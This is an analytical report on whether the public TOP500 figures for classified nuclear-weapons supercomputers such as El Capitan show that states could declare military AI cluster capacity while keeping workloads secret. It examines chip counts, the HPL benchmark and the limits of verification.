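# Nuclear weapons laboratory supercomputers as evidence that classified compute can be publicly disclosed

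## Weapons laboratories, the TOP500 list and the argument drawn from them

El Capitan is a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that the United States government uses to simulate nuclear weapons. It is second on the TOP500, a public list of the 500 fastest measured supercomputers. The latest edition, published on 16 November 2026, shows no change in the top ten since June, when LineShine, a Chinese machine, displaced El Capitan from first place (TOP500, 2026). The list includes El Capitan's maker, location, speed and power draw, but the weapons calculations that run on the machine are secret.

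Some people argue that if the United States can publish the size of a computer that works on nuclear warheads, states could publish the size of the computers on which their armed forces train and run artificial intelligence (AI), while keeping the rest secret. The strength of the comparison depends on why weapons laboratories own such computers, what kind of list the TOP500 is, and what an owner reveals by appearing on it.

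### Simulation in place of testing

El Capitan belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which in *Stockpile Surveillance and Assessment* (2022) calls itself a semi-autonomous agency within the US Department of Energy. The agency maintains the country's nuclear stockpile and pays for the computers at its three weapons laboratories: Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia.

The United States used explosive tests to check that its nuclear weapons worked, and carried out 1,054 of them between 1945 and 1992, according to the government count in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025). The last, Divider, took place under the Nevada Test Site on 23 September 1992. Less than two weeks later, President George H. W. Bush signed a nine-month moratorium into law. Jill Hruby, then administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), recalled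 in a statement that few people had expected it to last (NNSA, 2022), but President Bill Clinton extended it and his successors kept to it. President Donald Trump suggested in late 2025 that testing could restart, though that December the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear what change of policy, if any, would follow. In September 2026 the agency set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada, which, according to NNSA (2026), was meant to improve the detection of low-yield nuclear tests.

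After the moratorium, the laboratories had to keep vouching for an ageing stockpile without exploding any of its weapons. This led to stockpile stewardship, a programme that certifies nuclear weapons through experiments and simulation instead of explosive tests. Official accounts disagree about when it began. The Department of Energy (2017) traces it to the defence act for fiscal year 1994, NNSA (2024) gives 1995, and Hruby placed it after the signing of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. Clinton was already relying on the programme in August 1995, when he announced that the United States would support a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small. He said that the Secretary of Energy and the laboratory directors had assured him that stewardship could maintain the deterrent without tests.

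Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* sums up the change as a move from confidence through explosions to confidence through validated simulation. Predictions of how a warhead will behave are of little use until they are checked against measurements, so the laboratories still do experiments. In some of these, called subcritical experiments, scientists compress plutonium with explosives but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States had done 34 of them under the moratorium by May 2024. Every year the three laboratory directors and the commander of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces, send the President and Congress their assessment of the stockpile. As of 2022 the directors had certified for 25 years running that the stockpile needed no further underground tests.

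Weapons simulations need such large computers mostly because the work grows much faster than the resolution. A simulation of this kind divides an object into small cells and repeatedly calculates how conditions in each cell change over a very short time step. Halving the width of the cells in three dimensions produces eight times as many. The time steps usually have to be about half as long too, so doubling the resolution takes roughly sixteen times as much work. NNSA planners wrote in the mid-2000s that the programme's goal in its first decade was to simulate weapons in three dimensions at all, and that the next goal was to make predictions good enough to quantify "margins and uncertainties". The margin is how far a weapon's expected performance lies from the point of failure, and the uncertainty is how wrong that estimate could be. One simulation cannot establish either, so scientists typically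 run a problem many times with slightly different inputs to see how much the result changes. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, expect NNSA's demand for computing to keep growing beyond machines of El Capitan's class.

### The TOP500

The TOP500 list is unrelated to weapons. It began as an exercise for a small conference in Germany in June 1993, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), and its compilers have published it every June and November since. They wanted better market statistics on how many supercomputers there were, where they were and what people used them for. Taking part is voluntary. An owner or manufacturer submits a description of the machine and its speed on High-Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that times the solution of a large system of linear equations.

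That speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, or flop/s. One operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part, and an exaflop/s is a quintillion (a one followed by eighteen zeros) operations per second. El Capitan reached 1.809 exaflop/s. This measured speed, called Rmax, determines the ranking. The list also gives Rpeak, the hardware's theoretical maximum speed, which is calculated rather than measured. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares Rpeak to a speed of light for the machine.

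A speed in flop/s means little without the precision, the number of bits used for each number. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen significant decimal digits, and a 16-bit number about three. Shorter numbers are quicker to move and multiply, so the same chips perform many more operations per second at low precision. The TOP500 accepts only results in 64-bit arithmetic, which weapons simulation mostly relies on, whereas AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. The ranking of machines also changes with precision. On HPL-MxP, a companion benchmark that permits lower precision, El Capitan led in June 2026 with 16.7 exaflop/s, more than nine times its 64-bit speed, and LineShine came fourth.

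### What an owner can declare

A declaration here means that an owner or a state reports the computing capacity it holds. Capacity is what a machine could compute, given its chips, speed, memory, network and power. The workload is the programs the machine actually runs, their inputs and results, and how its time is divided between jobs.

The sixth-ranked machine on the TOP500 list, HPC7, belongs to Eni, an Italian oil and gas company. It is the same Hewlett Packard Enterprise model as El Capitan, with the same AMD accelerators and the same kind of network, and has a little under a third of El Capitan's measured speed. A reader could not tell from the hardware alone which of the two is used for work on warheads. El Capitan's site entry, "DOE/NNSA/LLNL", shows whose machine it is, but not which weapon the laboratory simulated or what the scientists found.

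One way an owner's declaration to the TOP500 list can go wrong is by being false. Livermore's reported 1.809 exaflop/s for El Capitan, for example, is correct if the machine runs the benchmark at that speed. To catch errors of this kind, the list's compilers cross-check their sources and, for a random sample of machines, ask whoever supplied the information to put them in touch with the site.

Every entry on the TOP500 list could be accurate and the list would still leave out large computers that people in the field know to exist. The Next Platform (2025), a trade publication, pointed out that the Chinese national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois do not submit their clusters, even if their staff run the test while setting the machines up. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) describes LineShine as "previously unlisted"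 when it entered at the top.

The TOP500 (2026) call for participation requires those who submit a machine to affirm that their information is "correct, complete and accurate", but this affirmation does not oblige them to submit every machine they own. The TOP500 description presents the list as the most powerful systems "known to us". That is good enough for market statistics, but under an arms agreement a machine missing from the list could be the violation.

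### A register of AI clusters

An AI cluster is a large set of AI chips networked to train or run AI models. In a register set up by international agreement, each member state would declare the clusters on its territory or under its control, giving at least their location, owner and capacity, so that other members could see who had what capabilities. Military clusters would be the hardest to include because their owners have the strongest reasons to hide them, but a register without them would omit the machines that rival states worry about most.

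Commercial clusters are much easier to see. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reported a tally by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, which put the biggest known AI data centres at a combined 15.8 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the AI computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The two largest of the 96 sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, accounted for about 2.1 million between them. Most of this hardware never appears on the TOP500, as Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) noted, so the list as it stands could not serve as the register. The weapons laboratories matter to the proposal because they are a case in which a state already publishes the capacity of computers that do some of its most secret work.

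### The argument in steps

A reconstruction of the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The weapons laboratories' supercomputers do classified work.
2. The capacity of these machines is public.
3. Publication has not exposed the work or done any evident harm.
4. Military AI clusters are like these machines in the respects that matter.
5. So states could declare the capacity of their military AI clusters while the workloads stay secret.

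Sequoia, an older Livermore machine, shows how the first two premises can both hold. NNSA announced, in a release that R&D World carried, that Sequoia had completed its "transition to classified computing" after a period of early science runs. The same release gave the machine's make, its laboratory and its speed of 20 petaflop/s, or 0.02 exaflop/s. The agency thus made the computer's size public while keeping its work secret.

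The third premise combines two claims, and one could be true while the other is false. The first is that foreign experts have not been able to work out the content of the simulations from the size of the machine. The second is that disclosure has caused no evident harm in a wider sense. A published figure might reveal nothing about warhead design and still help a rival decide how large a computer to build or where to direct its spying. The word "evident" also limits the premise to harm that outsiders could have noticed.

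The analogy depends on the fourth premise, which is also the vaguest. Weapons computers and AI clusters differ in dozens of ways, but the differences that matter are those that explain why publication was harmless in the weapons case, assuming it was. One possible explanation is that outsiders can infer very little about a simulation from a benchmark score. The analogy would then depend on whether they can infer equally little about what an AI cluster is used for from its size. Another is that everybody already knew that the United States had nuclear weapons and kept them in working order. In that case, the analogy would depend on whether a military AI programme is as well known, and El Capitan would give little reassurance to a state that wants to hide that its programme exists.

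People can draw two quite different conclusions from this. The weak one is that a state can declare the capacity of a classified computer without giving up the secrets inside it. This is the conclusion in step 5. It answers the objection that secrecy rules out any declaration of military computing, and that negotiators therefore need not ask for one.

The strong conclusion, that disclosure of this kind would be enough for an AI agreement, does not follow from the four premises even if all of them are true. It needs at least two more. The first is that other states could confirm that the declarations were correct and complete, which nobody has ever needed to do with the TOP500. The second is that they could learn what they want to know from capacity alone. Suppose an agreement forbids training AI models above a certain size, and a state truthfully declares a military cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents.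 Its rivals would know that it could break the rule, but not whether the cluster was training a forbidden model or planning supply routes, because the proposal allows the state to keep the workload secret.

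## What is public about El Capitan and what is withheld

Anyone can check the first three premises against El Capitan, because its owners and operators have published much more about it than its TOP500 entry. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) publishes hardware tables, a user guide, annual reports and slides from user meetings, and in January 2025 it let reporters photograph the inside of the machine.

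### The public record

The TOP500's compilers also publish the list as a data file. The June 2026 file, by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), includes El Capitan's chip, network, operating system and number of cores. It lists the area of use only as "Research", as it does for LineShine and for Frontier, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. WikiChip, a reference site on processors, has kept the figures from El Capitan's entry from before the laboratory submitted a faster run in 2025.

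The list has no prices, but Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) put El Capitan's cost at $600 million. The laboratory also had to bring new power and cooling to the building. *The Road to El Capitan*, a booklet by Auten and Epperly that the laboratory printed, reports that this work finished in 2022 for less than its $100 million budget and gave the site an 85-megawatt supply. The booklet also names the engineers in charge of the operating system, the storage and the installation, and includes photographs of several of them. Those names might well be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than the machine's speed.

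LLNL publishes a table for users that compares El Capitan with three smaller machines of the same design. It lists the number of cabinets, memory, maximum power and theoretical speed at three precisions, including 18.2 exaflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic. LLNL's public user guide covers the whole family of machines and explains how to get an account, choose a compiler and submit a job, with worked examples in C++ and Fortran. El Capitan's own system documentation is on the laboratory's classified side, according to LLNL's public web page for the machine, *El Capitan*.

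| Field | What is public | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Site and owner | Livermore, California; "DOE/NNSA/LLNL" | Meuer and colleagues |
| Cost | About $600 million | Axios |
| Builder | Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) | Meuer and colleagues |
| Chip | AMD Instinct MI300A | Meuer and colleagues |
| Network | Slingshot-11 | Meuer and colleagues |
| Operating system | TOSS, the weapons laboratories' own version of Red Hat Linux | Auten and Epperly |
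| Cores | 11,039,616 at first, now 11,340,000 | WikiChip; Meuer and colleagues |
| Rmax | 1.742 exaflop/s at first, now 1.809 | WikiChip; Meuer and colleagues |
| Rpeak | 2.746 exaflop/s at first, now 2.821 | WikiChip; Meuer and colleagues |
| Listed power | 29,581 kW at first, now 29,685 kW (about 29.7 MW) | WikiChip; Meuer and colleagues |
| Maximum power | 36 MW | LLNL |
| Cabinets | 90 | LLNL |
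| User manual | Public guide to the family of machines | LLNL |
| Unclassified sister machine | Tuolumne, a tenth of the size, Rmax 0.208 exaflop/s | LLNL; Meuer and colleagues |

Outsiders can learn a good deal about El Capitan from Tuolumne, a smaller machine that the laboratory set aside for open science. Tuolumne has the same chips, network and operating system, so when researchers publish how fast a program runs on it, they also reveal roughly how fast the program would run on a tenth of El Capitan.

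### Counting the chips

El Capitan's TOP500 entry does not give the number of chips, but readers can calculate it from the core count. That count includes both processor cores and accelerator compute units, and each of the machine's MI300A chips has both. AMD, which makes the MI300A, lists 24 processor cores and 228 compute units per chip, a total of 252. Dividing the listed 11,340,000 cores by 252 gives exactly 45,000 chips. The earlier count of 11,039,616 cores gives exactly 43,808.

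The division gave whole numbers both times, which is very unlikely to be chance. It also gives whole numbers for other machines with this chip: 4,608 chips for Tuolumne and 13,736 for HPC7, the Italian oil company's computer. As a second check, dividing Rpeak by the number of chips gives 62.69 trillion operations per second per chip for all three machines. LLNL's hardware table lists 250.8 trillion for a four-chip node, or 62.7 trillion per chip.

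An outsider can also see roughly why El Capitan got faster between its two entries. The second run used 1,192 more chips, or 2.7 per cent, and was 3.8 per cent faster, so most of the gain came from added hardware and the rest from about 1 per cent more speed per chip. The power draw hardly changed. TOP500's *El Capitan achieves top spot, Frontier and Aurora follow behind* gave the first run's efficiency as 58.89 billion operations per second per watt, and TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) gave 60.9 billion for the second.

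The total number of chips in the machine is less clear, because a benchmark run need not use all of them. Public node counts vary. The web page LLNL posted while El Capitan was still unclassified listed 11,103 nodes. An independent reference page, *El Capitan*, lists 11,136 in 87 cabinets. The laboratory's later page lists 11,424 nodes for ordinary jobs, plus 56 for debugging and 16 for logins. The hardware table has no node count, but 5,760 tebibytes of memory at 512 gibibytes per node implies 11,520 nodes.

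| Basis of the count | Nodes | Chips, at four to a node |
|---|---|---|
| First TOP500 entry, from the cores | 10,952 | 43,808 |
| Earlier web page, LLNL | 11,103 | 44,412 |
| Independent page, *El Capitan* | 11,136 | 44,544 |
| TOP500 entry since November 2025, from the cores | 11,250 | 45,000 |
| Later web page, ordinary jobs only, LLNL | 11,424 | 45,696 |
| Hardware table, from the memory, LLNL | 11,520 | 46,080 |

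Even a specialist can use two of these node counts in the same report. Jack Dongarra, one of the TOP500's compilers, compares El Capitan with the new Chinese machine in an appendix to *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026). One row lists 11,520 compute nodes for El Capitan, while another calculates its core count from 11,424 nodes. That calculation gives 11,515,392 cores, about 175,000 more than the TOP500 lists.

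Some of the disagreement may have arisen because the laboratory added three cabinets or counted the same machine in two ways. Both 11,136 nodes in 87 cabinets and 11,520 in 90 come to 128 nodes per cabinet. The laboratory usually quotes a peak speed of 2.79 exaflop/s, which fits 87 cabinets, but its hardware table lists 2.89 exaflop/s, which fits 90.

A 5 per cent spread in the chip count matters little for most purposes, but it matters more if the TOP500 is used as an inventory. If El Capitan has 46,080 chips, its current entry leaves out 1,080 of them. The entry is still accurate, because it describes a benchmark run. A register of military clusters would have to specify whether to count the chips installed, those available to users or those used in a test.

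### Benchmark first, classification later

El Capitan was unclassified when it first topped the list. NNSA and the laboratory announced its score of 1.742 exaflop/s on 18 November 2024. A month later, senior Livermore officials told reporters on a site tour that the machine would move to the classified network in mid-March, as Salem reported in *Wrap up* (2024).

The dedication ceremony followed on 9 January 2025. Visitors to the machine room normally leave their phones outside, but the laboratory made an exception that day, and ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (2025) published photographs of an open node with the chips, power regulator, network card and cooling plate labelled. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told the audience that El Capitan had well over 40,000 accelerators, which agrees with the 43,808 from the core count. The speakers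 also showed a simulation of a shocked tin surface divided into 139 billion zones, which had used only 2,048 of the nodes. A week after the ceremony, Livermore Vine's *The fastest in the world* (2025) reported that the machine was still in usability testing and that full classified deployment was expected in March.

Laboratory staff announced in slides for a user meeting on 13 March that the move to the classified facility would start on 17 March (England, Tomaschke and Futral, 2025, *El Capitan Systems*). They warned users that no data on the machine's main file system would be preserved. Production work was due in September.

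Slides from before a move can only give the plan. In its annual report, LLNL (2026) confirmed that the laboratory moved El Capitan to the classified network and, after six months of final preparation, put it into classified production in September 2025. Counting back six months gives March, as planned. (The report dates the machine's earlier unclassified research to "prior to March 2024", evidently a slip for 2025, since the laboratory did not unveil El Capitan until November 2024.)

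For the six months in between, England and colleagues planned for a few "friendly" early users to check that the machine still worked, and for scientists from the three weapons laboratories to port and validate their codes. They also left time after the move to finish work for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for applications of supercomputing. So a job could run on the classified network without being secret.

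The laboratory published a new score of 1.809 exaflop/s in November 2025, two months after El Capitan began classified production. The list doesn't date the run, but it probably took place after the machine moved to the classified network, because it used the equivalent of 11,250 nodes and the laboratory's web page from before the move gave only 11,103. That page may also have left some nodes out. Either way, the laboratory updated the public capacity figure for a computer in classified service, which is better evidence than the 2024 score that classified compute can be publicly disclosed.

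The laboratory had followed a similar routine with Sequoia more than a decade before. *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* (Johnston, 2013) describes a 96-rack machine that arrived in early 2012, ranked first on the TOP500 list that June and spent its first months on unclassified science, including turbulence, laser fusion and the electrical activity of the human heart. This work let the scientists and IBM, which built the machine, find faults before it moved to classified work, a transition that was complete by April 2013. Vulcan, a smaller machine of the same type with a quarter of Sequoia's speed, stayed open for unclassified research, as Tuolumne does now.

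In both cases the owner made most of its disclosures before the machine held anything secret. Reporters could take phones into El Capitan in January 2025 because the classified work had not begun. A state that already runs secret AI work on a cluster is past that stage. It would have to have its own cleared staff measure the machine, as Livermore presumably did for the second score, or rely on records from the time of purchase.

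### What the laboratory tells the public about the work

El Capitan's broad purposes are also public, even though it is used for classified work. LLNL (2026) lists them in the opening pages of the annual report as weapon certification, fusion research, the behaviour of materials under extreme conditions, nonproliferation and counterterrorism.

The laboratory also names the weapons. When it unveiled El Capitan, LLNL said that scientists would use the machine in work on the W87-1 and W93, two warheads under development. The annual report adds that the W87-1 will replace the ageing W78 on the Sentinel ballistic missile, with the first unit due in fiscal year 2033. It also links simulations on El Capitan to two cruise missile warheads, the W80-4 and the W80-5. Officials had named warheads in connection with earlier machines too. In 2013 the director of NNSA's computing programme said that Sequoia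 would support work to extend the lives of the B61 and the W78.

Officials have also described in general terms what the simulations include. Rob Neely, who heads weapon simulation and computing at Livermore, said the machine's power would let his colleagues include manufacturing imperfections and "abnormal and hostile environments", according to Nextgov's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* (2025). His statement shows that the laboratory simulates imperfect, damaged or attacked weapons, but not how any of them behaves.

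The laboratory's 2024 announcement also listed AI among El Capitan's purposes, including assistants trained on classified data and AI for discovering materials and optimising designs. NNSA (2025) announced the move of Venado, a machine at Los Alamos, to a classified network and the OpenAI reasoning models it runs there.

The most informative figure about El Capitan's work is its throughput. According to the annual report, the machine can run 3,000 three-dimensional problems a day at standard resolution, or 170 at high resolution. If those figures are for the whole machine, with its 45,000 chips, a standard problem takes 360 chip-hours and a high-resolution one takes about 6,350, nearly 18 times as many. Halving the width of the cells takes roughly 16 times the work, so a high-resolution problem probably has cells about half as wide.

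Outsiders can work out no more than that. The ratio does not show the size or number of cells in either case, or how much time the simulation covers. The figure also does not show how many problems the laboratory actually runs. It measures how much of this work the machine could do, so it would still be correct if the machine spent a whole month on fusion.

### What stays secret

The laboratory withholds the whole workload behind these categories: the weapons codes, their inputs and results, and how machine time is divided among jobs (the job mix).

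Livermore has disclosed some details of how its codes are programmed. At a public meeting of supercomputer users in April 2025, Draeger (2025), in *El Capitan Update*, showed how the laboratory's programmers had adapted a "TN burn module" for new kinds of hardware. TN is the usual abbreviation for thermonuclear, and burn is the fusion reaction. The slide explained how the team had changed the order of operations, processed many elements in a single call and taken temporary memory from a shared pool, all techniques that any programmer who works with graphics chips would recognise. It did not include the physics that the module computes. Several of the underlying general tools, such as RAJA and Umpire, are open-source software.

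The simulation inputs are more sensitive. They include the shapes and materials of a particular weapon, and the measurements that scientists use to tune a model. Without them, someone who obtained a code could run it but would not necessarily learn anything about the W87-1. An adversary could learn from the results how well a warhead performs and how close it comes to failing. A core count reveals neither, because the same 45,000 chips could simulate any design.

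The job mix is the least dramatic of the four secrets and the most closely related to computing capacity. If the laboratory published the hours that each warhead programme used, a rival could watch for a sudden rise and ask what had gone wrong with that weapon. The public record shows the total chip-hours available in a day, about 1.1 million, and some of the programmes that compete for them, but not how the hours are divided.

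### How far the first three premises hold

The first premise, that the machine does classified work, is true of El Capitan from September 2025 at the latest. It was not yet true when the laboratory measured the November 2024 score, so the November 2025 score is the correct one to cite as a case of classified computing made public.

The second premise, that El Capitan's capacity is public, is well supported. Two independent calculations, one from the number of cores and one from peak speed, give the same number of chips for the benchmark run. Whether the benchmark score is valid is a separate question. The total amount of installed hardware remains uncertain by a few per cent.

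The third premise is harder to judge. The evidence for its first half, that publication has not exposed the work, is fairly good. The hardware figures contain no information about a weapon's shape or materials, and the throughput figure reveals at most a ratio of resolutions. Any leaks come from statements the laboratory chose to make about the work. A declaration of capacity would not require such statements.

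The best support for the second half, "no evident harm", is what the owner, NNSA, has done. NNSA can read damage assessments that outsiders will never see. It had twelve years after Sequoia's move to reconsider publishing, and it then published the same kinds of figures for El Capitan and updated them once the machine was in classified production. If it had found serious damage, it probably would not have done so. But the laboratories also gain from publicity, for reasons unrelated to arms control, and they might accept modest harm in exchange. Their conduct therefore suggests only that any harm they know of is tolerable to them, not that there has been none.

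The absence of public complaints is weak evidence that publishing the figures did no harm. A foreign service that learned something useful from them would keep quiet about it, and an American agency that found out might classify the finding. El Capitan has also been in classified production for little more than a year, so the record is short.

More diffuse harm might not be recognisable even in hindsight. Dongarra dates the start of LineShine's hardware development to 2023, so El Capitan's score of November 2024 cannot have prompted the project. But the score came early enough to influence how large a machine the builders in Shenzhen installed. Outsiders cannot tell whether it did, and American officials could reasonably disagree about whether losing first place on a public list would count as harm.

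## How a benchmark shows capacity without showing the work

HPL, the benchmark behind El Capitan's published speed, is a free program that has nothing to do with weapons, although the weapons laboratories helped pay for it. *HPL* (Petitet, Whaley and colleagues, 2018) acknowledges a grant from Livermore and Los Alamos under ASCI, the weapons-simulation programme of the time.

HPL grew out of an appendix to the 1979 manual for Linpack, a software library for solving equations. The appendix listed how long 23 computers took to solve 100 equations, so that users could estimate the time for their own problems. TOP500 calls the benchmark "in some sense, an accident". The task is the same today, but the largest machines now solve tens of millions of equations at once.

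### Solving the equations

HPL solves a system of n equations with n unknowns, written as Ax = b, where A is the n-by-n table of coefficients, x is the list of unknowns and b is the list of right-hand sides. The system is dense, meaning that practically every equation contains every unknown. The program fills A and b from a pseudo-random number generator, a formula whose output looks random but is always the same for a given starting number, called the seed.

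Two equations, x + 2y = 5 and 4x + 2y = 8, are enough to show the method. The program moves the equation with the largest coefficient of x, 4x + 2y = 8, to the top. It then subtracts a quarter of that equation from the other one, which removes x and leaves 1.5y = 3. So y is 2, and substituting this into the top equation gives x = 1.

Moving the equation with the largest coefficient to the top is called partial pivoting. It keeps the program from dividing by very small numbers, which would magnify rounding errors. The elimination is called LU factorisation because it splits A into two triangular tables. L (lower) holds the multipliers, such as the quarter in the example, and U (upper) holds the simplified equations. The program then solves U from the last equation upwards.

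Elimination takes nearly all the operations. When k unknowns are left, the table has about k² coefficients, and the program does one multiplication and one subtraction on each, or about 2k² operations. Adding these up as k falls from n to 1 gives about (2/3)n³, so doubling the number of equations takes about eight times as many operations.

No single processor could hold a table of this size. Netlib's *HPL Algorithm* explains how the program divides it into blocks and distributes them across a grid of processors. At each step, some processors work on a narrow strip of columns and send the result to the others, which use it to update their own blocks. The score depends on the network as well as the chips, and processors at distant sites would lose much of their speed waiting for data.

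At the end HPL generates A and b again and checks how closely the answer fits. The difference between Ax and b is called the residual, and the program scales it as follows:

‖Ax − b‖ / (ε × (‖A‖ × ‖x‖ + ‖b‖) × n)

The double bars stand for a measure of size, and ε is about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, the relative rounding error of 64-bit arithmetic. In the output of a small 2019 test run that a user posted on GitHub, the answer passes if the result is below 16. An answer accurate to only 32 bits would normally fail by a wide margin.

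The speed is the standard number of operations, about (2/3)n³, divided by the time taken. The run on GitHub solved 5,040 equations in 9.86 seconds, or 8.66 billion operations per second. Because the number of operations is fixed in advance, an owner could inflate the score with a method that needs fewer. The residual check would not detect this. For example, a computer can find a rough solution in 16-bit arithmetic and refine it until it is accurate to 64 bits. TOP500 therefore bans this method, along with Strassen's algorithm, which multiplies tables of numbers in fewer steps, and software that imitates 64-bit arithmetic with integers.

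The HPL benchmark does not involve the programs or data the owner uses for its own work. Owners may replace HPL's solver with one tuned to their machine, but the new solver still works on random numbers generated by a public formula. To report a result, they need to release only a few figures, such as the number of equations, the time taken and the residual. A machine's TOP500 entry can also list its compiler and mathematical library, which show how the owner prepared the test but not what else the machine computes.

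### LineShine's run as a calculation

LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the list, is a good example because both the size of its problem and its running time are public. According to its TOP500 entry, it solved 37,647,359 equations. The run took 16,181 seconds, about four and a half hours. The score follows from these two numbers:

- (2/3) × 37,647,359³ ≈ 3.56 × 10²² operations
- 3.56 × 10²² operations ÷ 16,181 seconds ≈ 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

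This matches the published 2.198 exaflop/s, so the figures are consistent. That doesn't show that the run took place, since anyone could choose a speed and calculate a run time that fits.

The problem also has to fit in the machine's memory. Each coefficient takes eight bytes, so the table needs about 11.3 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Dongarra puts LineShine's memory at roughly 13 petabytes, so the table would fill about 87 per cent of it. TOP500's rule of thumb is to fill 80 per cent, because larger problems generally score better until the memory runs out.

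The hardware figures also agree with each other. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) lists 13,789,440 cores. Each node has two 304-core processors, so that total corresponds to exactly 22,680 nodes. At Dongarra's figure of 120.6 trillion operations per second per node, their combined theoretical maximum is 2.735 exaflop/s, close to the listed Rpeak of 2.736.

These checks are weaker for LineShine than for El Capitan. AMD sells El Capitan's chip to other customers, who can measure it. LineShine uses a custom processor, and Dongarra notes that its exact model, manufacturer and fabrication process are not stated. An outsider would therefore judge LineShine's score against a peak speed supplied by the people who built the machine.

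### What a genuine score proves

If LineShine's run was genuine, a single connected machine could do at least 2.198 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic for four and a half hours in 2026 or shortly before. It also had room for 11.3 petabytes of data and a network fast enough to keep its processors busy. A score achieved within the rules is a lower bound on capacity, because a machine that is too small cannot reach it.

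A machine's capacity can exceed its benchmark score, because the owner may leave part of the machine out of the run. In June 2026 LineShine's chief designer, Yutong Lu, showed a diagram of its network with 184 frames, the units that hold its nodes. At 128 nodes per frame, the machine has 23,552 nodes. The title of a Wccftech article, *China's LineShine Supercomputer To Hit 2 ExaFlops With 47,000 CPUs*, fits this total, since 23,552 nodes contain 47,104 processors. The benchmark run used 872 fewer nodes. Those nodes are only 3.7 per cent of the machine, but at the same efficiency they would reach about 0.085 exaflop/s, close to the 0.093 exaflop/s of Sunway TaihuLight, which led the TOP500 list in 2017.

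The unlisted part of a machine can be larger. Tom's Hardware's *AMD-powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer* reported in November 2024 that the ranking of Aurora, a machine at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, was based on a run that used 87 per cent of its hardware. Aurora's entry still had the same speed and number of cores in June 2026. If the whole machine now works, the list has omitted about an eighth of it for two years.

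Even the hardware that runs a benchmark may be capable of more than its score. ASCI White, an IBM machine for weapons simulation, reached 4.9 trillion operations per second in 2000 and 7.2 trillion in 2001, according to the historical table in TOP500's FAQ. It had 7,424 processors and the same theoretical peak both times. The second run solved a larger problem, and the engineers had presumably also improved the software. An outsider who took the first score as the machine's limit would have underestimated its performance by about a third.

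Owners who submit to the TOP500 want to rank highly, so they have a strong incentive not to understate their machines' capacity. Under an arms agreement that limited computing capacity, they would have an incentive to understate it. An owner could switch off some of the nodes, solve a smaller problem or use poorly tuned software, and the run would still pass the residual check. Verifying such an agreement would mostly require detecting these understatements, whereas HPL is good at detecting exaggerated claims.

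A score also does not show what other machines the owner has, or what happens to the tested machine afterwards. The TOP500's rules require a machine to be available for an extended period and exclude systems assembled only to run the benchmark. If the list's compilers find out about violations, these rules stop an owner from gaining a place with chips borrowed for a weekend. They do not restrict what the owner later does with the machine.

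### How the TOP500 checks a submission

Owners or manufacturers fill in a short submission form with the manufacturer, type of system, site, location, year of installation, processors, memory and field of application. For the November 2026 list, they had until 24 October to submit a machine and until 1 November to install it and send in a final Linpack result. The list came out on 16 November, so the compilers had about two weeks to check the last results.

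The TOP500 compilers' cross-checks and random sample of sites both rely on information from other people. TOP500 says the sample gives "basic information about the quality of the list in total". It can show roughly how many entries are wrong, but it will miss most of the wrong ones. The compilers also reserve the right to verify a result independently and to remove a machine from the list, with or without a reason. The rules include no routine inspections and no penalty beyond removal.

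For both LineShine and El Capitan, the owner's side ran the test and the list's compilers accepted the result. Commentators sometimes treat a place on the list as stronger evidence than this. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* (2026) said that China's claim of two exaflop/s had needed "independent validation" and had now received it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *LLNL caps SC25 with HPC leadership, major science advances and artificial intelligence* called El Capitan the fastest system ever verified. The best independent evidence for LineShine's size is probably its scientific use. Dongarra counts 14 submissions connected with the Gordon Bell Prize that used the machine, some on more than 20,000 nodes, and all of these would be much harder to invent than a benchmark score.

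The TOP500 FAQ warns that errors "are bound to exist" in the underlying table of Linpack results. Some listed speeds may not be measurements of the machine. According to TOP500's description of the list, the compilers in a few cases estimated a speed from two other measured system sizes or adjusted it for a different clock speed. When they did not receive the data they requested, they used the result for the next smaller system. That is a cautious substitute, but an inspector would want to know which entries it affects.

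The top entry on the list, LineShine, contains a figure that is almost certainly wrong. Entries have a field for the problem size at which a machine reaches half its top speed, and LineShine's is 29,880,729 equations. That is its listed problem size, 37,647,359, divided by the cube root of two and rounded to the nearest whole equation. A problem of that size needs half as many operations, but there is no reason it should also run at half the speed. Somebody seems to have misread the field and filled it in by calculation. The error doesn't affect the ranking, but it shows that an implausible figure can get through the checks even in the most closely watched entry.

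Dongarra's report has similar slips. A table in it gives LineShine 13,698,720 cores, the total for 22,680 nodes with 604 cores each instead of 608. The report also gives LineShine's score on another benchmark, HPCG, as 22.0 petaflop/s in the text and 21.0 in the table. Errors of this size are harmless in a ranking, but in a register of military clusters, other states would have to decide whether a discrepancy of 90,000 cores was a typing mistake or an attempt to hide something.

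### Measuring a machine on a classified network

Once a computer is on a classified network, outsiders can no longer log in and repeat the benchmark run. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) includes a chart of how many jobs of each size El Capitan ran, but the chart stops on 16 March 2025, just before the machine moved to the classified network.

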